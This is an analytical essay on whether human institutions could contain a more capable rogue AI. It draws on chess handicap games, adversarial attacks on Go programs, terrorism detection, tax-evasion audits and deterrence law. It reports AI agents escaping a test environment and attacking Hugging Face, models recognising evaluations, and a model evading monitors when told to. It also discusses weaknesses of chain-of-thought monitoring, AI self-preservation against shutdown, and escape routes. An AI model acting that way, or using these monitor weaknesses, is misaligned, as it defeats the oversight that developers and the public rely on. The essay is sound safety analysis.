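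Leela scored 71 per cent against players with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of about 2321 under the Elo formula. It did even better against the stronger players. It usually won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. The five humans who beat it all scored at least 97 per cent on a measure of accuracy, while some of those who lost scored above 90. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player now needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela in a slow game with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

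The humans did much worse in blitz, at about three minutes a side. Playing without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of about 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project infers that moving from blitz to a slow game is worth about 600 rating points to strong human players in these handicap games. This benefit from extra time favours institutions in conflicts that last for months, such as tax investigations, but not in those that an AI can finish within minutes.

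Unfamiliarity with Leela's style does not fully explain the grandmasters' losses in the blitz games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match by 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, even though he also had the advantage of moving first in eight of the fourteen games.

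Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a still larger handicap, in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without one knight. Kaufman, who runs the programs, offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored more than 86 per cent in the first 300 or so games against strong opponents, so he allowed them an extra second for each move. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day, but finished ahead by 20 to 14. Xiong said that his many earlier games against a version of Leela without a queen had helped. A weaker player may learn to beat a stronger one by practising against it, but Xiong needed dozens of games, and a government might not get a second attempt against a rogue AI.

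A given material advantage therefore made up for a much smaller gap in skill once people trained programs specifically to exploit human error. titotal, a casual player rated 1100, could beat Stockfish with an extra queen. Against the specialised Leela, a player now needs to be close to international master level to break even in blitz with the same advantage. This comparison overstates the change, because titotal played without that kind of time pressure, but the change is still large. A decade earlier, the best programs had been about even with typical grandmasters in blitz when they gave up only a knight. Measuring then how much material a human needed to beat a computer would have given a misleading idea of how safe the advantage was.

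Much of this evidence comes from people who chose to play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which analyses games on the website Lichess, gives several reasons to think that the figures overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or take a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse, and they may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The article's guess is that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

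The Jerusalem tournament avoided most of these problems but had few games. Allowing only for chance, a rough calculation puts Leela's true rating without a rook between about 2220 and 2460. Most of the players were also between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the tournament may have slightly understated Leela's strength.

Chess also differs from real conflict in ways that matter more than the size of the sample. Both players can see the whole board and have to take turns, so Leela gets no extra moves from thinking faster. It can't win over its opponent's pieces, invent new ones or hide that a game is in progress. titotal acknowledges that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But he points out that if people caught a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers,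 the imbalance in material could be far larger than in any chess game. He adds that intelligence is not much use against a missile already flying towards the AI's computers.

A reader of his essay objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. I think this is the main gap in the analogy. We can learn something from material odds about a fight in which both sides know their relative strength, but a capable adversary would try to avoid that fight until the odds had changed.

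### Blind spots in Go programs

A system can be highly skilled at a task and still make errors a beginner could spot. In the board game Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training an attacking program that reliably beat it. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to escape.

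A competent amateur could easily have dealt with the attacking program's moves. They worked against KataGo only because they led it into positions that it misjudged. One of the researchers learned the method and used it, without help from a computer, to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

If superhuman AI systems have similar blind spots, a much less capable defender might be able to exploit them. Developers would try to repair a weakness once they knew about it, but the repair might fail. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

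KataGo's developer made the first repair by adding examples of the trap to its training. The improved program defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new version of the attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It won 91 per cent of its games against a version from December 2023, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

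They then ran an arms race over nine rounds, training a defending program against the latest attacker and a new attacker against the improved defender. The final defender could beat nearly everything it had met in earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81 per cent of its games against it at a moderate depth of search. It used another variation on the ring. To a human, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

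Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced the program's type of neural network to test whether its design was to blame. The new program played at professional level but still lost to the same trap. They suspect the problem comes from training these programs mostly by having them play against themselves. If a program never faces an opponent that plays differently, its mistakes may never be exposed.

These results are the best evidence that a less capable side can beat a superhuman system through one specific weakness, but they don't show that people could find such a weakness in time. The attackers in these experiments could query the program they were attacking as often as they liked during training, and they could lose games without consequence. KataGo also could not detect during a match that it kept losing in the same way, which a more general AI system might be able to do.

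Developers have one advantage similar to the attackers'. If an AI system escapes, they will normally still have a copy, and they can test tricks on it before trying them on the escaped system. The copy becomes less useful if the escaped system changes itself, or if the copy recognises the tests and hides how it would really behave. An AI can also look for blind spots in a police force or a bank, and a large institution may take years to change a procedure after learning that it is unsafe.

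### When the adversary has the numbers

The numerical advantage of police forces depends on clever people being scarce. A brilliant criminal cannot hire a hundred others as capable as himself, but an AI system can have as many copies as there are computers to run them, all equally able from the start.

These numbers are already large. Anthropic reported about 30,000 concurrent AI agents in September 2026, nearly as many as the New York City Police Department has officers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI already had enough computing power to run millions of "digital workers", though only for the limited range of tasks its models could then do. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing power to run several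 hundred million copies for about a year each. His figure is so high because training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, and because he assumed a far larger training run than any up to that time.

If 30,000 hostile agents, Anthropic's figure, faced a security team of 50 people, each person would have to be 600 times as effective as an agent to match them under Lanchester's linear law, and 360,000 times as effective under his square law. Counting the agents as 300 teams of a hundred would make no difference. MacKay shows that regrouping a force in this way changes the result only if its members gain something from working together.

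The calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that every agent turns against the defender at once and that all of them can attack the same target. Agents can cooperate in an attack, as about 700 of OpenAI's did against the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but running many agents does not necessarily mean facing many rebels. Large groups of agents also have to coordinate, which may reduce their advantage, as it does for the vervet monkeys.

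Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Human voters have different backgrounds and make different errors, some of which cancel out. Ten thousand copies of KataGo would all fall for the same ring, so having them vote on each move would not help. Someone who found a trick that worked on one rogue copy could try it on all the others. A rogue AI could reduce this risk by using several different models, if it could get hold of them.

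Copying an AI doesn't give it bodies either, so a thousand copies cannot surround a house or carry a server out of a building, although they could hire or deceive people who can. For now, a defender would keep its numerical advantage in the physical world but might lose it in computer networks, where much of the fighting would take place.

Defenders can copy AI systems too. titotal suggests that a controllable AI might help people defeat a much more intelligent one that they can't control. A company that runs 30,000 agents could assign several thousand to watch the others, which in Lanchester's terms would add far more to its strength than hiring another fifty people. The watchers would need to be trustworthy, and if they were copies of the model they were watching, whatever made the others turn rogue might affect them too.

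## Surveillance, records and informants

A large police force is useful only if it knows where to send its officers. It can learn this from surveillance, usually without anyone having to outthink the suspect. A fraudster may work for years to build a false identity, but a clerk can expose it in a minute by noticing that two applications give the same phone number. The fraudster has to avoid every such mistake for as long as he stays active, because the police need only one good lead.

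### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Suppose that each act by a fugitive, such as renting a room or making a call, carries an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing him. His chance of staying hidden through n acts is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90 per cent after ten acts, 37 per cent after a hundred and about 13 per cent after two hundred. For any small risk p per act, the chance is roughly e^(−np), so it depends only on np, the expected number of exposures.

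A more skilful fugitive who cuts the risk per act tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, has an 82 per cent chance of getting through two hundred acts, but after two thousand his chance is back to 13 per cent. An AI agent might carry out two thousand acts in an afternoon. If it is ten times as careful as a human fugitive but also ten times as active, it runs about the same overall risk.

The fugitive also benefits if his risks are correlated. Suppose half of all fugitives use a good method with a 0.1 per cent risk per act, and half use a poor one with a 1.9 per cent risk. The average is still 1 per cent, but 42 per cent now get through two hundred acts, because most of those using the good method do.

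An act exposes a fugitive only if it leaves a trace that the police collect and somebody recognises what the trace means. If the police collect a trace of one act in 20 and recognise one trace in five, each act carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure. If they recognise only one trace in 50, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, which helps the fugitive as much as becoming ten times more skilful. The police could make up for this by collecting more, provided that the extra records don't overwhelm the people who have to read them.

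### How terrorist plots come to light

Terrorist plots are a good test of surveillance because the plotters try to stay hidden and the authorities try hard to find them. In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, counting only those meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18 of them. The other 68, about 80 per cent of the total, failed before that stage.

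The first clue to a foiled plot came from the public in 20 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state or local police in 15, and intelligence work, such as intercepted communications, in 13. The public and law enforcement therefore supplied more than 80 per cent of the first clues.

Few of these discoveries required brilliant detective work. In 12 cases a member of the public, sometimes an associate of the plotters, reported the plot. In another 12 a would-be terrorist tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an undercover agent or an informant. Investigators came across 12 more while looking into other offences, half of them unrelated matters such as traffic stops and parole violations. Searching for links across large databases, which politicians often call "connecting the dots", triggered the full investigation in only three cases. A later project examined more than 600 plots for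 mass attacks of all kinds. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* reports that public tips prevented almost two thirds of the foiled plots it highlighted.

Strom and colleagues used public sources, so they probably undercounted plots that intelligence agencies foiled in secret. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center makes the same point about such data in general, since intelligence successes get less publicity than failures. The 80 per cent success rate is also uncertain. An attack that kills people is hard to overlook, so the count of 18 is probably close to complete. But nobody knows how many plots failed or were abandoned without being detected, or how many of the 68 foiled plots would have led to attacks.

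The plotters were often careless too, and a more careful adversary would give away less. Schneier's *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail* describes a 2007 study of eight plots against aircraft and trains. The study listed the terrorists' poor security among the factors that helped the authorities detect plots at the planning stage.

Plotters who worked alone carried out nearly 30 per cent of their plots, compared with 16 per cent for groups. A lone plotter has no accomplices who might talk, and he doesn't risk trying to recruit an undercover agent. An AI system that worked only with its own copies might have the same advantage even with thousands of helpers, unless some of the copies reported the others.

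The authorities often failed because they did not use information they already had. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 plots that attackers carried out, and in four of these the authorities had not fully pursued the clue or passed it on. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia and then travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI in time. Before Nidal Hasan, an army major, shot people at Fort Hood in 2009, the FBI had read his emails to a radical cleric but decided that a research paper he was writing explained them.

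Attackers are also often known to somebody in authority. CNA's *Domestic Terrorists' Contact with System Stakeholders Before Attacks* (2024) covers 320 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Of these, 197 (62 per cent) had earlier contact with the authorities or service providers it calls system stakeholders. Such contact is easier to recognise as a warning sign after an attack than before one, because a great many people have it and never attack anyone.

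Collecting more reports can make sorting them harder. Strom and colleagues also interviewed 20 police officers, analysts and intelligence staff about how they handled reports of suspicious activity. One said the difficulty was using the information they already had, not gathering more. Local agencies tended to pass on anything with a possible link to terrorism, which risked filling federal databases with reports of little value. They rarely learned whether a report had been useful, so they could not get better at choosing what to send.

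### Informers in East Germany

Tips depend on somebody deciding to talk, as Kaczynski's brother did. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, relied less on luck because it placed informers throughout the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that in the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular staff and 142,000 unofficial informers, or 0.5 and 0.84 per cent of the population. Together they made up about one in 75 East Germans.

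Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and met secretly with an officer to report on friends, neighbours and colleagues. An informer could be much less clever than his target, as long as the target trusted him and talked in front of him. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away, which must have made it harder for an opponent to plant one.

Lichter and colleagues studied the effects of Stasi surveillance by comparing people who had lived on opposite sides of district borders, using surveys from after German reunification in 1990. The Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to recruit, so the density of informers could change abruptly at a border even where the counties on either side were otherwise similar. Where the density was one standard deviation higher, an increase of more than a third of the average, people's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations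 lower. They also earned 84 euros a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. These estimates compare heavier spying with lighter spying, so they don't measure the full effect of having a Stasi. They are also valid only if nothing else important changed at the borders, which Lichter and colleagues tested in several ways but could not prove.

The loss of trust can also damage surveillance. Strom and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the foiled American plots to tips from the public and informants, and warn that profiling people by race or religion puts such tips at risk. If a government recruits informers everywhere, fewer people may volunteer information.

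East Germany's many informers did not save the state. Identifying dissidents helps little once there are too many to arrest. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and protesters began to occupy the Stasi's offices soon afterwards.

### The tax returns that passed inspection

The Stasi's informers knew what a dissident sounded like, but a tax inspector may have a rich person's accounts and still miss what is wrong with them.

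The IRS, the American tax agency, audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105,167 of these audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Across most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had failed to report about 4 or 5 per cent of their true income. Among the richest 0.01 per cent, auditors found only 0.6 per cent unreported.

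Guyton and colleagues tested whether the very rich were simply more honest. From 2008 the American government took legal action against foreign banks, obtained records of hidden accounts and let evaders avoid criminal prosecution if they came forward and paid penalties. Of the people who first disclosed an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been through a random audit. The auditors had flagged a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases. Some auditors had not checked for foreign accounts, but even those who had checked flagged fewer than five people out of 41.

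These samples are small, and anyone a random audit caught would usually not have appeared on the later list. Guyton and colleagues therefore also compared the lists with all the random audits. Nearly 7 per cent of the richest 0.01 per cent appeared on their lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the audits implied.

The auditors also did not usually check whether a partnership or similar company had reported its income correctly before passing the figure on to its owners. When the IRS directly audited a random sample of one such type of company, it found that about 20 per cent of net business income went unreported.

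These auditors had the tax returns and the legal power to ask questions, but according to Guyton and colleagues, they would have needed more information, more resources or specialised staff to detect the sophisticated evasion. The evaders could hire people who knew how to set up a trust or a shell company, so they did not have to be brilliant themselves. Of 178 prosecuted cases of offshore evasion, at least 78 per cent involved such a structure.

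Guyton and colleagues explain this with a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost to become harder to detect. In a simplified version that ignores attitudes to risk, suppose concealment costs F and lowers the chance of detection from p to p′, and that detection would cost the taxpayer L in back taxes and fines. Concealment pays if

(p − p′)L > F

If a $50,000 arrangement lowers the chance of detection from 20 to 2 per cent, it is worth buying for anyone who stands to lose more than about $278,000 if caught. The largest evaders are therefore harder to detect than small ones. Frequent audits can strengthen the incentive to buy concealment, since they raise the chance of detection for people who don't.

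The evaders' advisers were too good for the general auditors but not for the IRS as a whole. Each year the agency also audited about 17 per cent of the richest 0.01 per cent because it suspected them or had singled them out for special attention. These audits alone found more unpaid tax than the random audits implied for the entire group. In the crackdown on foreign banks, the IRS didn't have to detect hidden accounts from tax returns once a bank had handed over its list of customers.

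### Watching software

A developer can watch an AI system far more closely than the Stasi could watch a dissident. Without an informer, the developer can record every command the system issues and every file it opens on the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes monitoring everything the model does inside the company, including the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever outside customers have it use tools, which the company says takes significant computing power.

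Developers can also replay the records. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped their test environment, well before they broke into Hugging Face. Detectives can't replay a past burglary to test whether a new alarm would have caught the burglar. The test probably overstates how well the new system works, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the test, and the next attack may look different. Real incidents so far have sometimes taken much longer to discover.

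Developers also have the advantage of being able to put copies of a model in the same tempting situation ten thousand times and count how often the copies misbehave. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, the developer should see it about ten times. But if the model recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, the expected number falls to two, and there is about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If every test contains the same giveaway, the developer may learn no more from ten thousand runs than from one.

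Models sometimes recognise tests. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures exclude any suspicion that a model did not write down. But a model that often mistakes real work for a test has some reason to behave well during real work too. Developers can make tests harder to tell apart from real work by making them more realistic.

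The volume of activity also makes monitoring difficult. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each took one action a minute, they would produce about 43 million records a day. A monitor that flagged one in 10,000 innocent actions would raise about 4,300 false alarms daily. If each took ten minutes to check, reviewing them would occupy 90 people full time.

Developers therefore have software read most of the records. In OpenAI's system, according to Business Today, automated probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. Staff see only what these monitors pass on, so they depend on them to understand what the model is doing.

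### Written reasoning as evidence

The monitors' most useful evidence has been a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. A suspect's written plans would be similarly valuable to police. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers check this text for an intent to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might be fragile, since changes in how developers build models could make the text less informative.

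The evidence was reassuring for a while. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. A model without that control will have difficulty keeping a plan out of its reasoning.

By September, OpenAI had found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. So the tests show mainly that Astra can hide things when told to, and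 give little reason to think that it does so by choice. The fall in flags is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that Astra behaves better or that it hides its behaviour better.

Astra does not seem to be an exception. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training and design affect a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and to control what it does write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but based on them it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models AISI had tested.

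Part of this decline results from companies' design choices. Fortune (2026) reported that a more efficient design that OpenAI used in Astra alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Such a standard could slow the decline, but a company that ignored it might gain a cheaper or more capable model.

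Seeing an agent's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor either. In a simulated security exercise described by Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the agent's actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations may have led it to overlook acts it would otherwise have flagged, much as Hasan's research paper reassured the FBI. But OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems. AISI also warns that different models from the same family may share blind spots, as copies of one model may.

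### Whether collecting or understanding fails first

As the capability gap grows, defenders will probably lose the ability to understand their records before they lose the ability to collect them, at least while the AI runs on computers they control. Recording what a program does takes access and storage, and recording a cleverer program does not take much more of either. Recognising that a series of ordinary-looking steps adds up to an attack is much harder if the attacker plans better than the person or monitor reading the record. With Astra, OpenAI still has every word the model writes and can inspect the numbers it computes internally, but it has lost some of its ability to tell from the words what the model is doing.

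Defenders can respond by using more capable monitors. Their success then depends on the gap between the adversary and the best monitor they can trust, which may be much narrower than the gap between the adversary and the human staff. If trustworthy monitors improve as fast as the systems they watch, defenders might be able to understand what they observe for a long time. But it is hard to know which monitors to trust, since the strongest ones available are likely to be closely related to the adversary.

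Collecting information could fail first if the AI escaped. A developer's records cover only its own computers, so the developer would have to search other people's machines for traces of the AI, much as the police search for a fugitive. An AI that was very good at breaking into networks might also alter the records of what it had done. Keeping the records on a separate computer that the AI cannot write to makes this harder, but people have to set that up in advance.

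An institution can also manage with less understanding if it forbids whatever it cannot explain. A bank can hold a transfer until the customer proves where the money came from, and a developer can block an agent from contacting any outside computer that nobody has approved. The defender then has to recognise only what it has allowed, which is much easier than recognising every possible attack. However, this approach also blocks a lot of legitimate work. That problem would grow with the capability gap, because overseers would often be unable to explain the most valuable work a superhuman AI could do.

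## Legal authority and the threat of punishment

A ban on whatever overseers can't explain works only if somebody can enforce it. The law helps defenders do this through compulsion and deterrence. Compulsion means officials can search, seize and detain without the target's consent, and order other people to help. Deterrence means people don't offend because they fear punishment. A rogue AI might have no reason to fear punishment, but it would probably still depend on people and companies that officials can compel.

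### Compulsion

To search a house, a detective has to persuade a judge that it probably contains evidence. She does not have to outwit the owner. Once she has a warrant, she can bring as many colleagues as she needs, and the owner's intelligence helps him only if he has already hidden what she is looking for. An order to a third party involves the target even less, since an employer can hand over payroll records or a landlord can produce a key, and the target may not find out until later.

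In 2013 the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran an online drug market called Silk Road from an encrypted laptop. Agents followed him to a public library in San Francisco, where two of them staged an argument behind him while another took the laptop. They took it while it was open because they might never have broken the encryption. Ulbricht had kept the site running for more than two years while several agencies looked for him, but his technical skill did not prevent them from physically seizing his computer.

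Banks, employers and landlords obey court orders partly because they would lose more by refusing than they would gain. A bank earns very little from a fugitive's account and could lose its licence for hiding it. Compelling one person therefore relies on deterring the people around him. They are usually easy to deter because they have property and a reputation to protect and little reason to take risks for a stranger.

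Officials also need to know whom to order and have power over that person. A court can't freeze an account that nobody has connected with the suspect, which is why many offshore tax evaders were safe until foreign banks handed over their customer lists. In June 2013, American prosecutors charged Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency, but he reached Russia that month, where American warrants have no force.

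### What deters people

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a gamble. Suppose it brings a gain g and carries a probability p of a punishment that the offender considers as bad as losing f. In the simplest version of the model, the offence pays if

g > pf

Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $80,000. The expected punishment is $8,000, so the fraud pays. If the police raise the chance of punishment to 15 per cent, the expected punishment rises to $12,000 and the fraud no longer pays. Raising the punishment to $120,000 while the chance stays at 10 per cent has the same effect. Governments may find harsher sentences tempting because passing a law is easier than catching more people.

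Real offenders don't treat the two changes as equivalent. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Nearly all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, rather than what happens in court afterwards. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

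Two of the studies he discusses show the contrast. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and face adult courts. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell very slightly at that birthday, and the drop could easily have been chance. In Buenos Aires, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions after terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in 1994. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks but hardly changed a couple of blocks away.

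An officer standing beside a car makes a thief more likely to be caught and the theft less likely to succeed. The thief weighs the gain times the chance of success against the punishment times the chance of being caught. An adversary who doesn't care about punishment still has reason not to bother with an attempt that will almost certainly fail. Lowering the chance of success could therefore deter an AI system that has no fear of punishment. The effect would be weaker if the AI lost nothing by failing, because it could keep trying.

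Most of this evidence comes from ordinary offenders, many of whom act on impulse. Someone who plans a crime for months may think harder about the sentence, but he may also be better at avoiding it. If a clever fraudster halves his risk of punishment from 15 to 7.5 per cent, his expected punishment falls from $12,000 to $6,000 and the fraud becomes profitable again. But clever people usually have good jobs and reputations to lose, which raises f and may explain part of their lower crime rate.

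### Al Capone's taxes

A careful offender can lower his risk of conviction for the crimes that the police most want to prove, but doing so for every offence in the statute book is much harder. Al Capone made a fortune from illegal alcohol and gambling in Chicago in the 1920s. He put little in writing, kept no bank account in his own name and left the violence to others. Potential witnesses feared him, and prosecutors never convicted him of murder.

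In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against another bootlegger, that people owe tax on illegal income. Capone had not filed a return for years, so prosecutors now had to show only that he had received a large income and paid no tax on it. Treasury investigators found ledgers that police had seized from a gambling house several years earlier, tracked down men who had kept the books there, and collected evidence of Capone's lavish spending. His tax lawyer, hoping to settle, had also admitted some income in a letter. When the judge learned that Capone's associates were trying to bribe potential jurors, he swapped the whole jury panel for another judge's. In October 1931 the jury convicted Capone of five tax offences, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

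Capone had to guard against every possible charge because the government could choose the one he was least able to defend against. But officials can also use such a broad range of laws to punish people they dislike, so courts and legislatures have good reasons to limit it.

Regulators could use broad laws against a company that hid a dangerous AI system, even if they could not prove that the system was dangerous. They might instead be able to show that the company misled its investors or broke a promise to its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against almost any kind of "unfair or deceptive" business practice, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

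The authorities would not need a Capone-style case against the AI system itself. Capone had a right to a trial, but current law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) note in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company can switch off its system without proving that the system has done anything wrong.

### What an AI system has to lose

Prison works on people because each person has one body and a limited lifespan. If the police seize a computer running one copy of an AI system, other copies can keep running elsewhere. If a thousand copies pursue the same goal, losing one may reduce their progress by only a thousandth. Fines don't threaten an AI system either, because it has no money of its own.

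The most obvious remaining threat is to shut down every copy or retrain the system. Salib and Goldstein argue that this threat adds little deterrence, because a system whose goals differ from its owner's already expects to be shut down or retrained. They point out that a company will prefer a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals to one that shares 40 per cent. Suppose a system puts its chance of replacement at 90 per cent if it behaves and 100 per cent if its developer catches it misbehaving. By misbehaving, it then gives up at most a tenth of the value it places on survival, even if detection is certain.

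Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives three further reasons to doubt that sanctions would work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that would disable a profitable product. A system more capable than people may be impossible to disable. Even if people could disable it, the threat might not influence it, because its motives could be very unlike those of a person or a corporation. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes a broader version of the second point. Licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, but a superintelligence might foresee and block attempts to constrain it, or manipulate people into doing what it wanted.

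The threat of shutdown would not deter an AI that didn't mind being shut down, but such an AI would also have less reason to resist. An AI that cared a great deal about surviving might behave well only until it expected to win a fight, so deterrence could fail when the defender needed it most.

### The people and companies around it

Authority over people is still useful even if an AI can't be threatened. An AI system needs somebody's computers, and it needs people to do physical tasks for it. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to act for them. Someone who rents a server or opens a bank account for a rogue AI can go to prison, depending on what they knew, and most people would stop if a police officer explained what they were involved in.

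This approach depends on those people knowing who they are dealing with. A landlord who receives a court order will usually obey it, but he can't report a tenant who has given him no reason for suspicion. An AI could run a legitimate-looking company whose employees believed their instructions came from a human manager. The company could hire lawyers to ask a judge to block a seizure, and the judge might well grant a delay, because courts are supposed to protect businesses from officials who act without enough evidence.

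The European Union has the most developed powers over the companies that build the strongest models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

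For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Under Becker's theory, that would not deter a company that expected to gain more by breaking the rules, or that thought the Commission was unlikely to find out. Losing access to the European market would hurt more, but the developer could still run the withdrawn model elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although a model could escape during testing.

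American law is more fragmented. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Kolt notes that both states' laws refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. Audits can reveal problems a company would prefer not to report, if the auditors are independent and competent enough to find them.

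The federal government has so far relied mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. In October he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but that does not by itself make the promises enforceable. If a company advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat that as deception.

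These measures apply to developers that regulators can identify and that want to stay in business. They are much better at preventing an escape than at dealing with an AI that has already escaped. They may not prevent one if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, because a fine can't take more than that. Chesterman suggests imposing strict duties of oversight and traceable code on developers, and requiring them to provide financial security for potential harms. That security would help pay for a large accident, but no insurer could compensate everyone for harm on the scale of a world war.

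### AI designed to obey the law

If punishment can't make an AI system obey the law, developers could try to build one that obeys it anyway. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They want governments to require this at least in high-stakes uses, especially in government. An agent would have to pass a test of its willingness to follow the law before a government department could use it.

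They compare this to a speed bump, which slows drivers without anyone catching and fining them. They also contrast two attitudes to the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because it might punish him. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept legal rules as standards for their own conduct. Developers may be able to choose which of these ways their software behaves, which they can't do with other people.

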